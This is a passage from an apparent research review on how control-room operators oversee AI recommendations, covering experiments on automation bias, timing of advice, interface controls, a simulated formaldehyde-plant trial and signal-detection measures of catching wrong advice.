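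For a control room, these results favour keeping the ranking and showing by default, next to each action, the one or two readings that could overturn the ranking. The students were novices who did one task at a time. Trained operators may scrutinise the evidence more, but they will also have more demands on their attention.

### When the advice appears

Even good evidence may not help if the operator sees it after accepting the answer. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people think before they can accept advice, for instance by delaying the advice or asking for a first judgement. The idea comes from checklists and diagnostic time-outs in aviation and medicine. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing reduced over-reliance in that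 experiment more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online participants viewed pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. Participants recorded an answer, saw the verdict of a system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and then answered again. The verdict helped overall, and most when viewing time was short. But when it was wrong, accuracy fell at every viewing time, even though participants had already committed to an answer. Unlike an operator, who can go back to the trends, they could not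 look at the faces again.

Physicians were harder to mislead, at least when they already had the right answer. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked dermatologists and primary-care physicians for up to three diagnoses from a photograph before showing them an AI suggestion. Both groups replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists adopted a wrong suggestion as their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians did so in 14%. No comparison group saw the suggestion first, so the physicians' expertise may explain the low figure just as well as their early commitment to a diagnosis.

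In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), lay people under time pressure decided faster when they saw the advice before making their own judgement, but they also over-relied on it more. Their accuracy was similar either way. Time pressure does not always increase reliance, however. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports no such increase with an aid that was 85% reliable, on a task where people were more accurate without it.

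*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that most closely resembles an operator's situation in an upset. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma clinicians listened to reports on injured children, each about a minute and a half long. They had until 30 seconds after each report to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display collected the findings as they came in, and in others it also gave recommendations at the end, three-quarters of which were right.

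When clinicians saw both findings and recommendations, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no support, and they took no longer. Findings alone brought no significant gain. However, the recommendations probably do not account for all of the improvement. In the cases with both, final answers given before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in the cases with findings alone, so chance or the mix of cases probably contributed.

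In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to get a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. When a correct recommendation did appear, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. Wrong recommendations led them to change a right answer to a wrong one only twice. Showing advice late seems to protect people from the AI's errors, but it also loses much of the AI's help.

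The network assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) can produce its list in under three seconds, so any longer delay before the operator sees it is the designer's choice. In an alarm flood, a compulsory 15-second pause could take up a quarter of the time the operator has for an alarm. It is reasonable to ask for a first judgement before showing the ranking only when the process leaves several minutes to spare, and to limit that judgement to one click on the suspected cause. When time is shorter, the readings and the ranking should appear together.

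### Accepting, changing and rejecting

Small details of the controls, such as the order of buttons, can change what people do with advice. Groh and colleagues gave physicians three buttons after each AI suggestion: make it the leading diagnosis, add it to the list of possibilities, or keep the existing list. Half the physicians saw the buttons in reverse order. When the "leading diagnosis" button was at the bottom, physicians chose it nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion to their list instead. Their leading diagnoses were also less accurate, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care physicians. The order did not affect how often they ignored the suggestion.

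These physicians lost accuracy because the suggestions were better than their own first answers. If the suggestions had been worse, putting "accept" on top would have done harm, so the result doesn't mean it should always go there.

In the formaldehyde-plant simulator described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an "acknowledge" button blinks whenever the suggestion changes. Participants who agree with the suggestion press the button and then carry out the steps themselves. But operators also acknowledge alarms, which means only that they have seen them, so using the same word for agreement invites people to press the button just to stop the blinking. The adviser for nuclear reactors in *The OAPS solution* (2026) limits how often it prompts operators to change a setting, to avoid overloading them.

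The network assistant has a better sequence. The operator selects an action from the ranked list, tests it in a simulation of the power flows and then confirms it. The test takes time, but it gives the operator information that an "Are you sure?" box does not. Nuclear plants also use two-step verification cards for manual actions. *AutoGraph* (2025) reports that six graduate students omitted no steps when they used the cards in a reactor simulator, but the group was small and nobody worked without the cards, so the study can't show how much they helped.

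None of these experiments counted the clicks needed to accept or reject advice in a plant, so the following allocation of effort is a judgement. The effort required depends on what will happen in the process, whether or not the operator agrees with the software.

| Decision | What it should take |
|---|---|
| Accept | Select the action, see its forecast effect, confirm: two clicks |
| Change | Edit the value or step in place, see the new forecast, confirm: two clicks plus the edit |
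| Reject | One click and no confirmation, or simply take another action |
| Emergency shutdown | The plant's existing control, always within reach and never behind the list |

Changing a recommendation should take little more effort than accepting it, because the right response may be close to the one on the screen. In the sepsis experiment, when the options shown were poor, the odds of a decision being high-quality were 3.7 times as high for decisions adjacent to those options as for other decisions.

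Rejecting advice doesn't change the process, so asking the operator to confirm a rejection would not protect anything. Requiring an explanation at that moment would also make it easier to agree than to reject, and the operator can give the reason once the plant is stable. Some of the clinicians questioned by Mastrianni and colleagues already worried that ignoring the AI could lose them their colleagues' trust or get them into legal trouble, and one trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid to go against it. Having to fill in an extra form would add to that pressure.

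### Two screens for the invented upset

Both screens use the same calculation, which ranks switching to the backup valve first. The gas detector is the one assumed above, and the software does not use its reading.

| | Poor screen | Better screen | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thing the operator sees | A flashing banner: "Recommended: switch to backup valve" | The flow trend, the valve's measured position and the three possible causes, with the ranking beside them | Lay people in a hurry over-relied more on advice that came first, but trauma clinicians often missed advice that came late |
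| Alternatives | Shutdown and inspection under "More options" | All three actions in one view, with a line for "another cause" | Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists often followed a wrong first item, perhaps because the list looked complete |
| Numbers | "High confidence" | Expected losses of 52, 80 and 97.5, and the loss if the line is leaking: 400, 80 and 600 | Accurate confidence labels brought Tatasciore and colleagues' students no net benefit |
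| Evidence | A "Why?" link to a paragraph of text | "Check the gas detector. If it sounds, shut down." | Students opened optional details in about 41% of missions, and explanations help most when checking is easy |
| First judgement | A fixed 15-second wait before any advice | One click on the suspected cause, only if several minutes remain | Forcing has mixed results and costs time |
| Accept | One large button that sends the command at once | Select, see the forecast, confirm | A forecast gives the operator a chance to notice a bad action |
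| Reject | A form with a compulsory reason and a supervisor's code | One click | Extra work would push operators towards agreement |

The "high confidence" label and the losses on the better screen come from the same model, so neither would reveal a wrong probability. The detector can reveal one because it is a separate source of information. An operator who always follows the poor screen's banner faces an expected loss of 52,000 euros. An operator who checks the detector, shuts down if it sounds and otherwise switches valves faces an expected loss of about 27,600 euros, assuming the check takes negligible time. The detector stays silent in one leak out of five, and the operator with the better screen will then also send more liquid into a leaking line.

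## What control-room experiments have found

Researchers can test whether AI recommendations help operators by having people run a simulated plant, some with the AI and some without it. The team that developed the formaldehyde-plant system ran such an experiment with 92 people and has published several analyses of the results since early 2024. The later analyses cast doubt on some of the early conclusions.

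### The formaldehyde-plant trial

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which divided volunteers into four groups of 23 and gave each group a little more support than the one before. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with a few PhD candidates and professors. The volunteers' average age was 25.

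| Group | Alarm list | Written procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Group 4 had a suggestion box beside the on-screen procedures. It showed the likely cause of the fault, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and gave a shortened procedure with the value to enter. The box was the only difference between Groups 3 and 4, so comparing them shows what the AI added.

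Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and adjust a pump to hold the pressure in the meantime. The third was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Only a colleague out in the plant could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor stable until the 18th minute.

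A session took about two hours, half of it training. Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, answered questions as they worked and filled in questionnaires after each scenario.

### Faster responses, but no fewer errors

The fullest analysis of performance is *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which used data from 87 of the participants. The table compares the AI group with the group that had only on-screen procedures.

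| Measure | Tank pressure control fails | Main nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No significant difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No significant difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No significant difference | Less severe with AI | No significant difference |
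| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI clearly made people faster in the two easier scenarios. Some of that gain probably came from the early warning, because timing started when the fault began, not when the alarm sounded. The AI group also had better "overall performance" ratings in those scenarios, but Amazu and colleagues based those ratings on recovery time, so they mostly measure speed too.

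Errors are the more important measure for safety. An error meant failing to restore the tank pressure, letting the plant shut down or, in the third scenario, letting the reactor overheat. Almost everyone succeeded in the first scenario, so the AI had few errors to prevent. Errors were common in the third, but the AI did not significantly reduce them.

Colouring alarms by priority is a much simpler change than adding a recommender, and it did significantly reduce participants' errors in the alarm flood compared with all-white alarms (p = 0.034). A plant company that wants fewer mistakes during floods might therefore do better to improve its alarms before it buys a recommender.

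*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* compares 47 participants with and without the AI and suggests why the advice helped so little in the flood. The setting recommended by the reinforcement learning agent kept swinging up and down, so anyone who followed it had to make constant, abrupt changes while also handling the alarms. Such advice may suit an automatic controller, but a busy person cannot carry it out. The AI group's accuracy fell in this scenario and its reported workload rose. The researchers suggest that either the software could take over once the operator approves, or the operator could handle the upset manually.

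Amazu and colleagues also built two statistical models of who succeeds, and these disagree about which group did best in the alarm flood.

| Group | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: paper procedures, white alarms | 22% | 31% |
| 2: paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| 3: on-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 36% | 43% |
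| 4: the same, with AI | 31% | 45% |

The form of the models probably explains much of this. The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so each step from group 1 to group 4 has the same effect, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise. The Bayesian network lets the groups differ in any pattern, so its ranking deserves more weight. Amazu and colleagues accept that ranking in their conclusion and suggest that paper may have been simpler and more familiar in a difficult situation. Still, each group had only about 21 people, so the gap between 36% and 31% amounts to one person.

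### Workload and situation awareness

In the comparison of 47 participants, people reported lower average workload with the AI on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that rates six factors, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The averages are on a common scale from 0 to 1, so they show the direction of the difference better than its practical size.

The results for situation awareness are inconsistent. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, which an operator needs to notice bad advice. In a preprint from February 2024, Abbas and colleagues reported that the AI increased it. The journal version, published that September, repeats this in its abstract and conclusion, but its detailed results show lower awareness with the AI. In another 2024 paper, Mietkiewicz and colleagues wrote that AI guidance improves performance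 but may reduce awareness as operators come to depend on it.

Lower awareness is the better reading of the detailed results, but the measures themselves have weaknesses. One was the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that participants completed after each scenario. Its score is

SART = U − (D − S)

where U is how well people feel they understand the situation, D is how demanding they find it, and S is how much attention they give it. Someone who needs to concentrate less can therefore score lower while understanding just as much. A low score may be a sign that the AI made the job easier, or that the participant had stopped following the plant.

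The other measure was a set of spoken questions during the run. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that most people heard the first question around the sixth minute, but the AI group could hear it as early as the second. The questions also differed. Other participants had to say which alarm to check first, while the AI group had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. A person could answer the AI group's question by reading the suggestion box, without understanding the plant.

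Eye tracking showed that, while the critical alarm was active, participants with the AI looked more at the suggestion box and less at the written procedures. They also looked at each point for longer and made smaller, slower eye movements. The researchers interpret this as more focused thinking, and possibly as a sign that the task felt less demanding or engaging. For oversight, it matters whether participants also looked at the readings that could have contradicted the AI's suggestions.

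### Heart rate and pupil size

In the 2024 paper, the researchers took a lower heart rate with the AI as a sign of less stress. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) did not confirm this in a more careful analysis, which compared 21 people who had the AI with 20 who did not. Pulse averaged 72 to 74 beats per minute with the AI and 80 to 83 without it, depending on the scenario, but the difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for differences in people's resting pulse (p = 0.148). Skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly either.

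Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller with the AI, a significant difference (p = 0.003). Mietkiewicz and colleagues are probably too confident in treating this as strong evidence of lower mental load. Their analysis counts each person's three scenarios as separate observations, which tends to make p-values too small. Pupils also react to brightness, and the AI group spent more of its time looking at a different part of the screen.

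### Which behaviours predict a correct response

In 2025, Amazu and colleagues looked for signs that an operator was about to fail, using behaviour that a real control system could record without eye-trackers or smartwatches. If a plant company could detect such signs in its ordinary logs, it could send help in time.

In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the best predictor of an error, followed by the scenario. Response time and the number of alarms acknowledged and plant displays opened contributed less, and the type of support contributed almost nothing. The scenario and the number of alarms also had the most weight in the logistic regression, but the type of support was more important there than in the Bayesian network.

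Time to first action did not help predict errors in either model. This may help explain the trial's main result, because the AI helped people start sooner. In the logistic regression, however, opening more plant displays was associated with fewer errors. This association is worth testing among trained operators, who can also use those displays to check advice against the state of the plant.

The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of runs correctly, whereas a rule that always predicted success would have been right 72% of the time. The network still missed more than a fifth of the errors. Its accuracy also overstates its usefulness as a warning, because Amazu and colleagues counted alarms over the whole scenario. An operator who is failing sets off more alarms, so the model is partly detecting failures that have already begun.

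With the questionnaires added, situation awareness became the strongest predictor and the number of alarms dropped out of the model. But participants filled in the questionnaires after the run, when many would have known how it had ended, and those who knew they had overheated the reactor were likely to rate their own understanding lower as a result.

The 2024 comparison came closer to a live warning. The researchers fed the logs second by second into a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. They report 95.8% accuracy in predicting failure during the alarm flood, often well before it happened. They identified the "failure" state by matching the inferred states to participants who had failed, so the model still needs to be tested on new people and at another plant.

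### How participants used the advice

The *Lessons Learnt* paper reports from observation that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first. Others skipped crucial steps while following it and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through a full procedure.

Some participants tried to follow both the procedure and the AI's shortened version, which repeated much but not all of it. When they thought the two conflicted, as sometimes happened, they tended to stop using the AI. This is worrying because the choice depends on which source feels familiar rather than which one fits the plant's condition. An operator who notices a conflict should be able to settle it by checking an instrument reading.

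Participants failed to follow advice from a supervisor as well as from the AI. In the third scenario, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to because the other alarms kept distracting them. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake when trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue.

In a closer look at six members of the AI group, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, while the least experienced favoured the AI. One participant ignored the AI, failed, and then gave it a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed it. The researchers guess that this person thought the AI would have led to a better result. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but it would be a problem for oversight if the people least able to judge the AI's advice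 were the most likely to take it.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that the software hide its suggestions at first, so that operators rely on their own judgement and call up the AI if they cannot resolve the situation. The trial did not test this arrangement, and its results give some reason for caution. The AI's clearest benefit was speed, and that benefit would shrink if operators had to ask for help. Some participants also overlooked the suggestion even when it was on the screen. A compromise would be to show the early warning at once and hold back only the recommended action.

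### Whether any of the advice was wrong

The 2024 comparison tested how useful the AI's advice was. It treats the recommended settings as optimal and describes no deliberately wrong advice. One of its performance measures is the distance between a participant's setting and the AI's. Participants who stayed closer to the AI recovered faster, which is good evidence that the advice was sound. But every departure from the advice counts against the participant on this measure, so someone who copied each value without thinking would have scored best.

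Participants may have seen one real error, the software's initial misdiagnosis of the nitrogen supply failure. But the software corrects it after about ten seconds, too soon to show whether anyone would have caught a mistake that persisted.

A trial based on the invented upset would have the same gap if the control valve had really failed in every run. Switching to the backup valve would always be right, and the group with the AI would probably finish sooner, but the company would not know how many of its operators would check the gas detector if the line were leaking and the software still recommended switching. To find out, it would have to include some runs with a leak, as Mastrianni and colleagues included wrong recommendations in their trial with trauma clinicians.

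### Nuclear plants and electricity grids

A 2012 nuclear trial by Hsieh and colleagues also found decision support useful. It tested a system that helps operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. According to the 2024 formaldehyde paper, 32 graduate students used the system after training and a qualification test. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%. Participants reported less mental workload and preferred having the system.

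Unlike the formaldehyde trial, this one found fewer errors as well as faster decisions. One reason may be that choosing the right procedure is a narrower task than keeping a reactor stable during a flood of alarms. The figures combine all decisions, so they cannot show what the students did when the system suggested the wrong procedure.

The most relevant case for electricity grids is GridOptions, the tool for overloaded lines that is already in use. Operators used to come up with plans themselves, but now they choose one of the tool's plans and carry it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes AI support in such control rooms as still at an early stage, and predicts that the tool will need to link to other software and cover everything from advance planning to real-time operation.

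Installing the tool in a control room does not by itself show that operators catch its bad plans, but unlike a student trial, it offers a chance to study professionals using the tool in their own work over a long period. If the network company recorded the plans the tool offered, the operator's choice and what happened to the lines afterwards, it could look for plans that operators accepted but should have rejected.

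### Students, small groups and short sessions

The formaldehyde team discloses most of the trial's limits. It chose students because the work took place at a university, and designed the scenarios so that students could manage them. Participants in the 2024 comparison rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that real operators may face other difficulties and respond differently to the AI.

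This distorts the results, but the direction is hard to determine. Trained operators are better placed to spot a bad recommendation, and the preferences of the six participants suggest that operators might rely on the AI less. They also need less help, so the AI could save them less time. But operators who have seen a system give good advice for months may check it less than a student who first used it an hour ago.

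The trial could not show such a change because each participant used the AI in only three scenarios. Amazu and colleagues note that they measured immediate effects, not lasting ones such as fatigue or burnout. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments on repeated use, and its review includes two of the formaldehyde team's papers. The obvious approach for a plant is to repeat the test in its crews' regular simulator training, with a wrong recommendation at a point they cannot predict.

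The fixed order of the scenarios is also a problem, because the hardest one, the alarm flood, always came last, when participants had the most practice but were also the most tired. Fatigue may partly explain the weak result for the AI in that scenario, although the group without the AI was tired too.

Groups of about 21 were large enough to detect the big differences in speed, but too small to rule out a moderate increase or decrease in errors. "No significant difference" in errors therefore does not mean that the AI had no effect on them.

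To address these limits, the team proposes further studies with more people, real operators and other kinds of plant. It also proposes a "digital twin" of the operator, a computer model that could replace human participants and allow many more runs. Such a model could help compare screen layouts cheaply. But it would have to be trained on data from trials like this one, and data only on how people respond to good advice provide no basis for predicting how they respond to bad advice.

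## Measuring wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A company that wants to know whether its operators catch bad advice has to count both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Counting only one is misleading, because an operator who rejected everything would never accept wrong advice. In the invented upset, the software's recommendation to switch to the backup valve can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

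| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong (the line is leaking) | Wrong acceptance: more liquid enters the leaking line | Right rejection: the operator shuts down |
| Advice is right (the valve has failed) | Right acceptance: the flow recovers | Wrong rejection: a needless shutdown |

Before counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, someone has to decide which advice was wrong. In the hypothetical upset, the ranking is correct based on the software's own figures, even if the line turns out to be leaking. A fair rule for judging operators counts advice as wrong only if a reading available at the time, such as the gas detector's, would have revealed the problem.

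### Sensitivity and criterion

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They propose studying error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone. The theory separates how well a person can detect errors from how readily they report them.

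Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and F the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of one half gives 0, and smaller shares give negative numbers.

The theory assumes that recommendations vary in how suspicious they look to the operator. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it is 0 for an operator who can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the operator starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the operator is reluctant to reject.

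### A thousand recommendations

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The operator rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones. H is 0.40 and F is 0.02, so d′ is −0.25 + 2.05, or about 1.8, and c is about 1.15. This operator can tell bad advice from good fairly well but seldom rejects anything, and accepts 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations.

The rejection rate is 3.9%. Someone who rejected recommendations at random at this rate would catch only about two of the 50 errors, so the rate alone doesn't measure the quality of oversight.

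| Operator | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Handled correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 95.1% | 1.8 |
| Rejects at random | 2 of 50 | 37 of 950 | 91.5% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% | Not defined |

Overall accuracy is not much better as a measure, because someone who accepts everything scores almost as well as the operator in the example. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how accuracy can also hide a change in judgement. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of words contained a certain theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy or d′, but they led people to require less evidence before deciding that the theme was there. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but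 their criterion was no different. The experiment measured judgements about the words, not about the AI's advice, so it supports the method more than it supports any prediction about operators.

When an operator rejects nothing, z is infinite and d′ has no value. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests with few errors, is to add one half to each count, so that H becomes (wrong advice rejected + 0.5) / (wrong advice given + 1). This correction can mislead when wrong advice is rare. It gives the operator who accepts everything a d′ of about 0.9, only because right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. A company should therefore always report the four counts alongside d′.

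### How ready an operator should be to reject

An operator with the same d′ and a criterion of 0 would catch 41 of the 50 errors but also reject 175 right recommendations. Whether that is an improvement depends on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best threshold. If only the extra cost of each mistake matters, it becomes

β = (share of right advice / share of wrong advice) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a wrong acceptance)

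The operator should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely under wrong advice as under right advice, and the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d′.

If all 1,000 recommendations had the stakes of the invented upset, switching during a leak would cost 320,000 euros more than shutting down, and shutting down when the valve has failed would cost 70,000 more than switching. β would then be 19 × 70/320, or about 4.2, and the best criterion would be about 0.8. At that setting, the operator would catch 27 errors and reject 43 correct recommendations. The total cost of mistakes would fall from 10.9 to 10.3 million euros, compared with 16 million if the operator accepted everything.

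If better software gave wrong advice only 0.5% of the time, the same formula would put the best criterion at about 2.1, and the operator would catch just 12% of the errors. Far fewer wrong actions would go through overall, but the low detection rate would result from sensible behaviour rather than carelessness.

### How often people accept wrong advice

The experiments closest to control-room work used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that between 21% and 75% of participants in earlier studies followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. These participants could have checked each diagnosis by opening a few readings.

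A meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a sample of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted those recommendations less on average. People who give advice a low trust rating in a questionnaire may therefore still accept it.

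Expertise probably helps, but the evidence conflicts on how much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. But when Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong suggestions on mammograms, very experienced readers' accuracy dropped from 82% to 46%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Inexperienced readers' accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%. The suggestions came from a simulated AI that was right on all of the first ten images and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

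Under-reliance can be more common than over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Training such people only to be more suspicious could make their decisions worse.

### Rare errors, workload and good experience

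People miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it with visual searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one. Airport screeners and radiologists are also susceptible. In baggage screening, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers shift their criterion as threats become rarer, making fewer hits and fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects in each image, so they may never see the target.

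Effort alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of an image the person had not yet looked at. Judging recommendations differs from searching for a shape in a picture, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a control room. But wrong advice that appears a few times a year is at least as rare as the targets in these experiments.

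Good experience with an aid has a similar effect, though a single bad experience seems to matter more. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested this with 88 engineering students in the life-support simulation. The students learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test to take part. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and half the students also saw it fail at the start of the session.

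| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 | 20.4% |
| Had seen the aid fail | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 4.5% |

The longer run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, and the difference in the first row was in the opposite direction to the one expected. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the results don't show what happens after months of good advice. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which people monitored highly reliable systems less carefully.

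Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. A log of opened displays would have shown that these students had checked the advice, so such a log can prove that an operator skipped a check but not that a check was done well.

The evidence on workload is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but that it also occurs with a single task if the advice is hard to verify. Some studies find that people rely on automation less under time pressure. The students in the life-support simulation had two side tasks, including recording a carbon dioxide reading every minute, but nobody did the job without the side tasks for comparison.

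An alarm flood should make operators less likely to detect wrong advice, because they have less time to check it. Some models of monitoring, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises, assume that people look at information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it. Verifying a diagnosis in the life-support simulation took two to four readings. When an operator has a minute per alarm, each such check delays the response to another alarm. The formaldehyde-plant trial could not test this prediction because it included no deliberately wrong advice.

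Having people carry out the actions themselves may not help much either. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out after approval. Automation bias appeared with all three. However, they also describe a flight-simulation study of icing in which pilots did worse with a wrong recommendation than with wrong information alone, so it remains unclear whether limiting what the aid does reduces the bias.

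### When people and AI do better together

A person who catches some of the software's errors may still not improve on it, because they also reject some good advice. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

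*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences are given as Hedges' g, in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among set options, as an operator with a ranked list does.

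The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The two together outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At recognising birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the scores were 55%, 73% and 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

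A good AI is hard to improve on because the operator must reject wrong recommendations at a much higher rate than correct ones. If every rejected error leads to the right action, the operator in the 1,000-recommendation case raises accuracy only if H is more than 19 times F. The ratio is 20, so the gain is one recommendation in a thousand. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, H would have to be more than 99 times F.

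But accuracy counts all mistakes equally. With the stakes of the invented upset, the same operator cuts losses by almost a third while hardly changing accuracy. A negative average in the meta-analysis is therefore a poor reason to remove operators from a plant, where wrong acceptances can cause far larger losses than wrong rejections.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work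 caused this. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some coding errors probably remain.

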